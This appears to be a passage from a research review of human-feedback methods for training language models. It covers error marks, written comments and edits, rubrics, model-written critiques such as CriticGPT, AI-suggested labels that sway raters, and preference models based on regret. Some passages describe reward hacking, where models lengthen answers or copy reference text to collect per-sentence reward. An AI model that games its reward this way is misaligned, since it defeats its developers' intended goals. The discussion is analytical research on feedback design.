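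ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are closer to the feedback in the early studies, because they are optional. Like Cobot's designers, OpenAI therefore faces the question of whether a silent user is satisfied, indifferent or annoyed. OpenAI does not say in its two reports how many answers receive a rating, or how it handles unrated answers in training.

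## Feedback richer than a choice between two answers, 2022–2026

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue for asking raters to mark the errors in an answer. In their example, someone asks a language model for the three most common gases in the atmosphere, and it names nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. The third should be argon. If a rater still chooses this answer over a vaguer one, the reward model learns only which answer the rater preferred, not which part was wrong, how serious the mistake was, or what the model should have written.

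A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a reply to a yes-or-no question. It carries less if the reward model can already partly predict the result. If the model correctly gives one answer a 75% chance of being chosen, the choice adds 0.81 bits on average, and at 90% it adds 0.47. Ranking four answers produces six comparisons but carries at most 4.6 bits, because only 24 orders are possible.

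A written comment contains many more bits than a choice between two answers, but most of them may be useless to the learner. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues therefore measure information by how much a person's input is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty. They add that the kind of input also affects how well people teach, so one that could convey more in theory may convey less if people find it hard to use.

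### Marking errors inside an answer

Wu and colleagues had paid workers mark errors in answers to questions that came with reference passages. The workers marked three kinds of fault: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable claims; and missing information. When two workers marked the same answer, they often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. One judged the relevance of each part of a sentence, another the facts in each sentence, and the third the completeness of the whole answer.

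The language model then received several rewards for one answer. In the paper's illustration, it answers a question about boiling water at high altitude with a false sentence followed by a true one. The false sentence receives 0.3 for relevance and -0.5 for accuracy. The true one receives 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy, and the whole answer receives 0.3 for completeness. Ordinary RLHF would give the answer one number, and the language model would need many examples to learn which sentence had lowered it.

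For comparison, the same workers judged pairs of answers to the same questions, and the researchers trained another model on those judgements in the usual way. Workers then compared the two models on 200 new questions.

| | Model trained on marks better | Tie | Model trained on comparisons better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71% | 9.5% |
| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45% | 24.5% |

The lead on completeness, 39 questions to 19, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead on overall quality, 61 to 49, easily could be. Workers also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in the answers of the model trained on marks. Training on comparisons had also reduced factual errors, but it had made the answers more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent than before reinforcement learning. A single overall judgement can obscure this kind of trade-off, because a rater who prefers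 the more accurate answer cannot also mark it down for padding.

Annotators took about six minutes per question to mark one answer, and about the same time to compare four answers in all six possible pairs. The trial was therefore fair in annotation time, although the comparisons covered more answers. Writing an answer themselves took people about 15 minutes. Even so, the model trained on marks gave more factual and complete answers than one trained only to imitate human-written answers to all the training questions.

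Some of the benefit of marks may come from the timing of the reward. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector in place of raters. One version received a single reward for the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it. These rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant. The worst toxicity score among four attempts averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The sentence rewards added no information about the toxicity of the final text as a whole, so the improvement must have come from locating the toxicity.

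### A reward for every sentence

Rewarding every sentence also brings back the problem of Knox and Stone's wandering robots, which a single score per answer avoids. A model that receives 0.8 for each true and relevant sentence can increase its total reward by writing more of them. In the boiling-water example, the reward for the true sentence more than makes up for the false one.

Wu and colleagues do not discuss this connection, but one of their tests fits it. When they removed the reward for relevance, the model's answers became 76% longer and copied large amounts of text from the reference passages. Copied sentences are usually accurate, so each one could earn a reward for accuracy. The completeness reward probably also contributed, since a longer answer leaves less out. With all three rewards, answers were only about 5% longer than before reinforcement learning, so the relevance reward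 seems to have limited the problem.

The choice of weights therefore matters. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer became 46% longer. The accuracy model passed 86% of sentences, up from 76%, but the relevance model passed 43% of the text, down from 64%. A developer can use these weights to make answers shorter or more thorough without collecting new judgements. But somebody has to choose them, because the raters' marks do not show how much irrelevance is worth tolerating for a gain in accuracy.

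### Comments and edits

A rater who writes "you left out the date" explains both what is wrong and how to fix it. Ziegler and colleagues made the case for written criticism in 2019, but few models could have used it then. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could follow a simple written instruction to remove up to three named words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive ones. Only the largest versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, did so more than a negligible share of the time, and GPT-3 did not appear until 2020.

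Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, built a training method around such comments. It repeats three steps:

1. The language model reads the prompt, its first answer and a person's comment, and writes several revised answers.
2. The system selects the revision that best incorporates the comment.
3. The developers train the language model on the selected revisions.

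On summarisation, this worked better than training on human-written summaries. Combining comments and comparisons worked better than using either alone, and produced summaries of about human quality. This suggests that the two kinds of feedback are complementary. A comment can lead to a better answer than any the model first offered, while comparisons help to rank the answers it already gives.

The method depends on the model understanding the comment. If a rater writes that a summary is vague about the date, the model may invent one, which follows the comment but makes the summary worse. Training on that revision would teach the model to invent dates. Developers can catch some of these mistakes by asking people to check the revisions, but this adds to the cost.

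Raters can avoid the misunderstanding by editing the answer themselves. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface for collecting five types of feedback and gives two ways to use such a correction. A developer can train the model to imitate the corrected answer, or treat the correction as a comparison in which the corrected answer is preferred to the original.

The second option needs no new training method, and comparing an answer with its edited version is unusually informative. Two answers from a language model usually differ in many ways, so a preference between them doesn't show which difference mattered. If a rater changes only "carbon dioxide" to "argon", the preference must come from that change. But edits can also introduce bias. If raters mostly add missing information, the edited answers will usually be longer, and the reward model may learn to favour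 length.

Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset, released in 2025, includes written feedback and edits. Developers can use this data to train one model to criticise answers and another to revise them, so people do not have to comment on every new answer.

### Separate scores and written rules

Earlier HelpSteer datasets asked raters to score each answer on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate scores show why a rater liked an answer, and a developer can weight them differently. Suppose one answer scores 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence, and another scores 3 and 4. If correctness has 80% of the weight and coherence 20%, the first answer wins 3.6 to 3.2. With equal weights, the second wins 3.5 to 3.

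Scores also bring back the differences between generous and strict raters that comparisons had removed. Even when raters score each quality separately, one who likes an answer's style may also give it a higher score for correctness.

With a rubric, a person writes the criteria and a language model applies them. For example, an answer to a medical question might earn five points for telling someone with chest pain to seek urgent care, earn three for asking when the pain began, and lose four for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that recommends urgent care and a drug but asks neither question would score 1, and its scores on the individual criteria would show why.

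A person can write a rule once and have it apply to thousands of answers. Constitutional AI already used general written principles this way in 2022. Stumpf and colleagues' participants had often wanted to give their email classifier this kind of general advice.

However, a rubric cannot penalise a fault that its author did not anticipate, and the model applying it may misread an answer. The criteria can also introduce bias, as those built from supportive values did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. A rubric replaces some of the rater's judgements with its author's rules, which can be easier to inspect but affect every answer graded with them.

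### Nine ways in which feedback can differ

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, by Metz and colleagues, draws on a survey of 141 papers published between 2008 and 2024 to classify feedback along nine dimensions, which help to show how these channels differ. The last column shows where the usual comparison between two language-model answers falls.

| Dimension | Possibilities | Usual comparison |
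|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, or no intent to teach | Evaluate |
| Expression | Explicit or implicit | Explicit |
| Engagement | Offered freely or given on request | On request |
| Relation | About one item or relative to another | Relative |
| Content | A particular case, a general feature, or the circumstances of the feedback | Particular case |
| Actuality | About observed or imagined behaviour | Observed |
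| Time span | One step, a segment, a whole attempt, or behaviour in general | Whole answer |
| Size of choice | Two options, several, or unlimited | Two |
| Exclusivity | The only source of reward or one of several | Only source |

Each alternative to choosing between two answers changes several features of the feedback at once. An edit gives an instruction, and the rater isn't limited to a fixed set of options. An error mark still evaluates an answer the rater has seen, but it applies to a small part of that answer. A written principle describes a general feature and can cover answers that no model has yet produced. Sophie's players tried to instruct the robot through a reward signal that could only express an evaluation.

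Metz and colleagues also list seven qualities of good feedback. It should be expressive enough for what people want to convey, easy to give, definite (recorded with its uncertainty), independent of context, precise (consistent when repeated), unbiased and informative. No kind of feedback is likely to do best on all seven. They expect comparisons of observed behaviour to be the most consistent, partly because comparisons give people few options. They expect instructions and descriptions to feel more expressive, especially when the learner performs badly or the teacher is an expert.

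These expectations come from the literature and the structure of each task, because the framework does not include an experiment that measures all the channels on all seven qualities. The framework's main practical lesson is that the best channel depends on the task. Metz and colleagues suggest simple explicit feedback for tasks with a clear outcome, and more expressive feedback for open-ended ones such as writing a story.

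### Tests with simulated people

Two experiments compared or combined types of feedback more systematically, but neither used human raters. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained programs to control simulated robots and vehicles in ten environments, using six types of feedback supplied by another program.

| Type | What the simulated teacher provided |
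|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 based on a clip's true reward |
| Comparison | The clip with the higher true reward |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour |
| Correction | An expert clip that did better than the learner's clip from the same starting point |
| Description | The average true reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The group with the higher average true reward |

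Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons in various environments. The two kinds of description generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. When the researchers added random errors to the feedback, reward models trained on descriptions lost less accuracy than those trained on ratings or comparisons.

Metz and colleagues say these results challenge the assumption that comparisons are better than other kinds of feedback. The results do show that a learner can make good use of other kinds when someone can supply them. But the simulated teacher didn't have the inconsistent, drifting standards that make human ratings unreliable. It could also give the average true reward for a group of situations more accurately than any person could. The researchers acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

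The experiment also used 10,000 items of each type of feedback, without accounting for the time people would need to produce them. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take about 11 hours, while 10,000 demonstrations would take about 167 hours if each took a minute. A fair test would give each type the same number of hours, as Wu and colleagues' trial roughly did.

The researchers then combined all six types of feedback by averaging the rewards they predicted. One version gave more weight to the reward models that were more certain. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the combination matched the best single type. For a walking robot, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a selected few types could work better than combining all six. Adding types of feedback can therefore add errors as well as information,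 so developers still have to find out which ones help.

Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, kept the comparison and added a simple explanation. After choosing between two clips, the teacher marks the moments that mattered most to the choice. To use these marks, the method checks how much a small change at each moment would alter the predicted reward. It then trains the reward model to be sensitive to the moments the teacher marked. The full penalty is

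total penalty = error in predicting the choice + a × mismatch with the marks + b × sensitivity across all moments

where a and b are weights. The last term reflects an assumption that people usually base a choice on only a few moments.

Karalus tested this on three simulated robots with a budget of 700 comparisons and found that the explanations could speed up learning. The teacher was again a program, restricted in some ways to make it realistic. It could easily identify the important moments, whereas a person may choose on a general impression and invent a reason afterwards. The result shows that accurate explanations help the learner, but the experiment did not test whether people can provide them.

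### The case for keeping comparisons

Metz and colleagues think comparisons remain standard because they are simple enough for crowdworkers and produce relatively stable judgements. Comparisons are also easy to train on, since they need only one formula and an instruction to pick the better answer. Wu and colleagues needed three reward models, three weights and a definition of each error, and they acknowledge that every new task would need its own definitions.

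Another advantage of comparisons over demonstrations is that the learner can become better than its teacher. Cui and colleagues explain that a ranking does not require either option to be ideal. A person who cannot play chess well may still recognise the better of two games, and the learner can extrapolate beyond both. But when both options are equally bad, the person cannot indicate what a good one would look like.

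Speed is a weaker reason to use comparisons for long answers than for the short clips of 2017, which contractors compared in seconds. Raters must read long answers and find their faults to compare them properly, so marking those faults may add little work. Marking them also made the task clearer in Wu and colleagues' trial, where workers agreed more about each kind of error than about which answer was better overall.

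The reward models showed a similar difference. The model trained on overall preferences predicted them correctly 57.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. The completeness model, which also compared two answers, was right 70.9% of the time. The pairs differed between the two models, so the gap is not an exact measure of the benefit of specific questions. But it suggests that "which answer is better?" can be hard to learn from when each answer has several faults.

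The argument about mental effort is the least tested. Karalus let teachers mark moments but not individual sensor readings, partly because choosing among readings would add to their mental load. The precaution was sensible, but experiments with a simulated teacher cannot show how much load people can handle. Cui and colleagues cite research linking heavier workloads to worse performance on other tasks, and a study finding that different kinds of teaching impose different mental demands. When they wrote their survey, they knew of no study that had tested whether those demands affected what the learner learned. They add that researchers usually measure the burden of teaching by time or by people's own reports of effort, which vary widely.

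Users of a finished product have even less reason to make an effort than paid raters. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) observe that people still give language models a thumbs up or down. They criticise the assumption, common in active learning, that people want to be efficient labelling machines. For a chatbot with millions of users, though, a button may collect more useful feedback than a form that hardly anyone fills in. The case for simple feedback is therefore strongest when judgements are quick or voluntary, and weakest when developers pay people to study long answers.

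### Postponed or rediscovered?

The developers of the first language-model pipelines knew that comparisons missed some information, and Stiennon and colleagues explicitly left edits and written explanations for later. The results with small language models suggest that it was reasonable to wait before using comments. But developers could probably have tried error marks earlier, because Wu and colleagues trained on them successfully using T5-large, a model released in 2019 and far smaller than GPT-3.

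Later researchers drew on the older studies to different degrees. Wu and colleagues cite none of the studies of live teachers. They started from research on evaluating machine-written text, which had found that people struggle to compare answers with different mixtures of faults. Karalus cites Amershi and colleagues' review and the work on TAMER. Metz and colleagues cite the TAMER and COACH papers in reporting their 2025 experiments, and their framework discusses the mouse interface that Thomaz and Breazeal used. Cui and colleagues draw on more of the early literature, including the studies of Sophie's Kitchen and of robots that ask questions.

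Richer feedback was therefore mainly postponed, with some independent rediscovery by researchers who study text. The newer work also only partly matches the older finding. Stumpf and colleagues showed that people had more to say than a label allowed, but did not test whether a program would learn better from it. Wu and colleagues tested what the model gained from more detailed judgements, without measuring whether raters had felt restricted by comparisons. A study would show whether people want to say more when judging is their paid job if it let raters choose freely among channels, as Kaochar and colleagues let their teachers do, and recorded what they chose and how long they took.

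## What raters are shown about the model, 2022–2026

Comments, edits and error marks let raters tell developers more. Metz and colleagues distinguish this feedback from information that passes from the learner to the person, which has to be accurate but also simple enough to understand. This information could help the rater judge an answer, for instance by pointing out a mistake. It could also give the model's own judgement, perhaps with its uncertainty, or show how past ratings have changed the model.

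The papers on the first language-model pipelines describe raters who saw a prompt and its possible answers. OpenAI has since published two experiments in which contractors also saw model-written critiques, and in one they saw the model's confidence in each critique. These were trials, so they don't establish what raters see in production in 2026.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to find faults in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a model wrote that a story about "king Steve" took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game.

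The researchers asked contractors to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight model-written critiques that they could use, edit or ignore. Contractors with critiques found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. For the model's own summaries, the share in which contractors found a fault was 54% without critiques and 78% with them, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

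The extra criticism could have been mistaken, because a contractor may accept a critique that merely sounds right. To check, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Each summary's writer then judged whether the contractors had found the flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Summaries with a hidden flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
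| Contractor found the flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The share of valid criticisms barely changed, but contractors made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose too. This matters if raters mark an answer down as soon as they find one fault. Even with help, contractors missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

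Saunders and colleagues showed contractors each critique alongside the model's estimate of how likely the critique was to be valid and helpful, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the critiques from that of the scores. A lack of critiques is also weak evidence that an answer is sound, because the researchers found signs that their models could detect flaws they couldn't explain. The researchers had first tried to help contractors compare answers, but found that task harder to work with. Their main result is about finding faults rather than making the comparisons that most reward models learn from.

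### Critiques of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to quote parts of a program and say what was wrong with them. To create examples with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT on the rankings.

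For comparison, contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT's raters had already noticed, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

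CriticGPT also raised far more trivial or imaginary problems than people did. A critique with more comments has more chances to catch a real bug, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers controlled this balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and keeping the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + weight × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique makes three comments and scores 2.0, while another makes six and scores 1.4. With a weight of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique ranks higher, 2.3 to 2.0, but with a weight of 0.3, the longer one does, 3.2 to 2.9. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help raters most.

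In another test, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique already on the form and could change it. They often deleted comments, but less often added or reworded them. The edited critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false alarms. The contractors were therefore more useful for removing the model's mistakes than for finding what it had missed. All this code contained known bugs, so the tests could not measure how often a false alarm would make a rater reject a correct program.

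The researchers also used a model trained in the same way to check answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When the model found a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

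The 24% covers only answers in which the model had found a problem, so it does not mean that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding faults. Suppose the model flagged 25 answers out of 100, including all 6 that a second rater would have marked down anyway. Then 6 of the 25 flagged answers, or 24%, would be marked down even if the critiques had no effect on anyone's judgement. The model would still have been useful for choosing which answers to check again.

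McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but they did not train one on judgements made with critiques, which would have been expensive. They warned that critiques could also introduce consistent biases.

### Suggested labels and matters of opinion

A suggested label, unlike a critique, gives raters no reasons to check. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested such suggestions with 410 people recruited online. Most of the experiment used 200 quotes from discussions in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines. The 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Not wanting to get the virus", often required interpretation to apply.

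Five people labelled each quote. Some worked without help, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The suggestions appeared as plain text, as text that identified them as coming from AI, or as highlighted choices on the form.

| New York quotes | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4 labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
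| GPT-4 labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 (plain text) |

The suggestions did not save time, although an extra question about how useful they were may have caused part of the delay. People who saw the suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. They did no better or worse on simple test questions, so their greater confidence is weak evidence of greater skill. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

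Rosenthal and Dey had found in 2010 that people labeled items more accurately when they saw a system's prediction. The two results are compatible. Suppose 40% of people would choose a label unaided, and suggesting it persuades half of the others, so that 70% choose it. The suggestion raises accuracy by 30 points if the item has a correct label and the system suggested it, but it adds a 30-point error if developers are trying to measure what people think.

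If a suggestion raised the share of raters choosing the suggested option in a comparison from 40% to 70%, the reward gap would change from -0.41 to 0.85, and the reward model would learn the opposite of the raters' unaided preference. Majority voting enlarges the shift. If five people choose independently, the chance that at least three pick the suggested option rises from 32% to 84%.

Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels people chose, but the experiment had no correct answers for checking whether the labels became more or less accurate. The suggestions may have reminded people of applicable labels they would otherwise have overlooked among the 20 available. The experiment does show the danger of using assisted labels to test the model that suggested them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unwanted labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against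 labels people chose alone and 0.79 against labels they chose after seeing its suggestions as plain text.

A second model may not be an independent check either. Labels from Meta's Llama 3.1 were closer to GPT-4's labels (a score of 0.62) than to people's unaided labels (0.44).

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence, or some alternative labels, might make people less inclined to copy the model's label. They did not test this, and Rosenthal and Dey's participants were most accurate when they saw the prediction without its uncertainty. Developers could avoid this copying by having raters record their own judgement before they see the model's, which would also show how often raters change their minds after seeing it.

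### What people's comparisons measure

Raters can also have a different idea from the algorithm's designers of what they are supposed to compare. The reward model in the 2017 experiments was based on the assumption that people tend to choose the clip with more total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examined whether people choose this way. Knox and Peter Stone, who had developed TAMER together, both worked on the study.

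They proposed that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions, a quantity called regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = best score available at the start - (score during the clip + best score available at the end)

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination, each move loses 1 point, and arriving earns 50. One clip shows two moves towards the destination and another shows two moves away. Both clips score -2, so a formula based on total reward predicts that people will have no preference between them.

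| Clip | Score during the clip | Best score available at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves closer | -2 | 47 | 45 - (-2 + 47) = 0 |
| Two moves further away | -2 | 43 | 45 - (-2 + 43) = 4 |

The researchers taught people on Mechanical Turk a game of this kind, in which the van could also collect coins, hit roadblocks or run into a sheep. They then had these people compare short clips of the van's movements. After removing those who had misunderstood the game or paid too little attention, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

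Regret predicted the choices better than total reward did. The average penalty, calculated as in reward-model training, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. These penalties correspond to assigning probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% to the choices people made, so neither formula predicted individual choices well. But people did take account of where the van ended up as well as what it had earned. Knox and Stone had argued in 2009 that people do this when they give rewards, and this experiment found that they also do it when they make comparisons.

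Knox and colleagues also identified a problem that arises because comparisons cancel a bonus given equally to both options. Suppose a learner loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If it earned 1 point per step instead, people who judged by total reward would make the same choices between clips of equal length, but the best strategy would be to avoid the goal forever, as Knox and Stone's wandering robots did. A reward model that assumes people choose by total reward cannot distinguish the two cases from such comparisons, whereas regret changes with the best strategy.

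In most language-model training, raters judge a complete answer as a single action, so there is little difference between the two formulas. The difference matters more when raters compare excerpts from a long task. For instance, a rater comparing two partly finished programs could judge what each one does so far or how easily someone could finish it.

### Changing the raters to fit the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap between people's choices and the algorithm's assumptions by changing how people choose instead of finding a better formula. They used the same delivery game and randomly assigned people to groups steered towards total reward, regret or neither.

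The researchers first displayed each clip's total reward or regret, without telling people to use it. In a second experiment, they removed the display and instead taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, letting them practise with feedback. They also taught some people in the delivery game and then had them compare clips from a spaceship game. Finally, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the others asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

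| Change | People per group | Did choices move towards total reward? | Did choices move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, different game | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, but not significantly |

The display had a clear effect, but it required knowing the true reward, which is what RLHF is supposed to discover. Teaching is more practical, though it may tire people. Those who learned to calculate regret and then learned a second game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains why the lesson did not carry over. But the untrained group already chose largely by regret, so there was also less room for improvement.

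The researchers then trained reward models on the choices and checked how often each led to nearly ideal play. Most of the changes helped, including teaching regret before the second game, which had not measurably changed people's choices. Teaching total reward for use in the same game made the results worse, even though people followed the formula more closely. The researchers think this happened because the right rewards are hard to recover from choices based on total reward.

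Rewording the question is the easiest change, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to random places, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with". They wanted people to consider the likely score after each clip, but the only significant shift in choices was towards regret, which in this version was a different quantity. Each group had nine or ten people, so one or two unusual participants could have affected the results.

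The players had learned the game's scoring rules, so the researchers could change how people expressed a goal without changing the goal. Raters of language-model answers usually have no such rules. Asking them which answer is more accurate instead of which they prefer may produce more consistent data, but it also changes what the developers learn, because someone who prefers a less accurate answer for its kindness can no longer say so.

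### Showing raters the effect of their ratings

Saunders, McAleese, Schroeder and their colleagues gave people information about individual items but did not show them how their judgements had changed a language model. Sophie's players, by contrast, could see how their feedback changed the learner. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that people could teach better when a learner showed what it predicted they would do next.

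Raters could get a similar view of a language model if developers showed them answers to the same prompts from before and after an update. This would show the combined effect of all their ratings. To show one rater's effect, developers would have to retrain the reward model without that person's judgements and compare the results. In a team of 40 who share the work equally, each person supplies 2.5% of the judgements, so the difference might be too small to see.

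Raters who saw their influence on the model might take more care, just as Sophie's players gave more feedback once they saw that it was working. They might also stop giving their honest preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues (2024, 2025), which found that people often change their judgements when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own view to teach it a norm. For example, a rater who sees that the model has become too wordy might start choosing the shorter answer even when the longer one is better. The reward model would then be trained as if the rater really preferred short answers.
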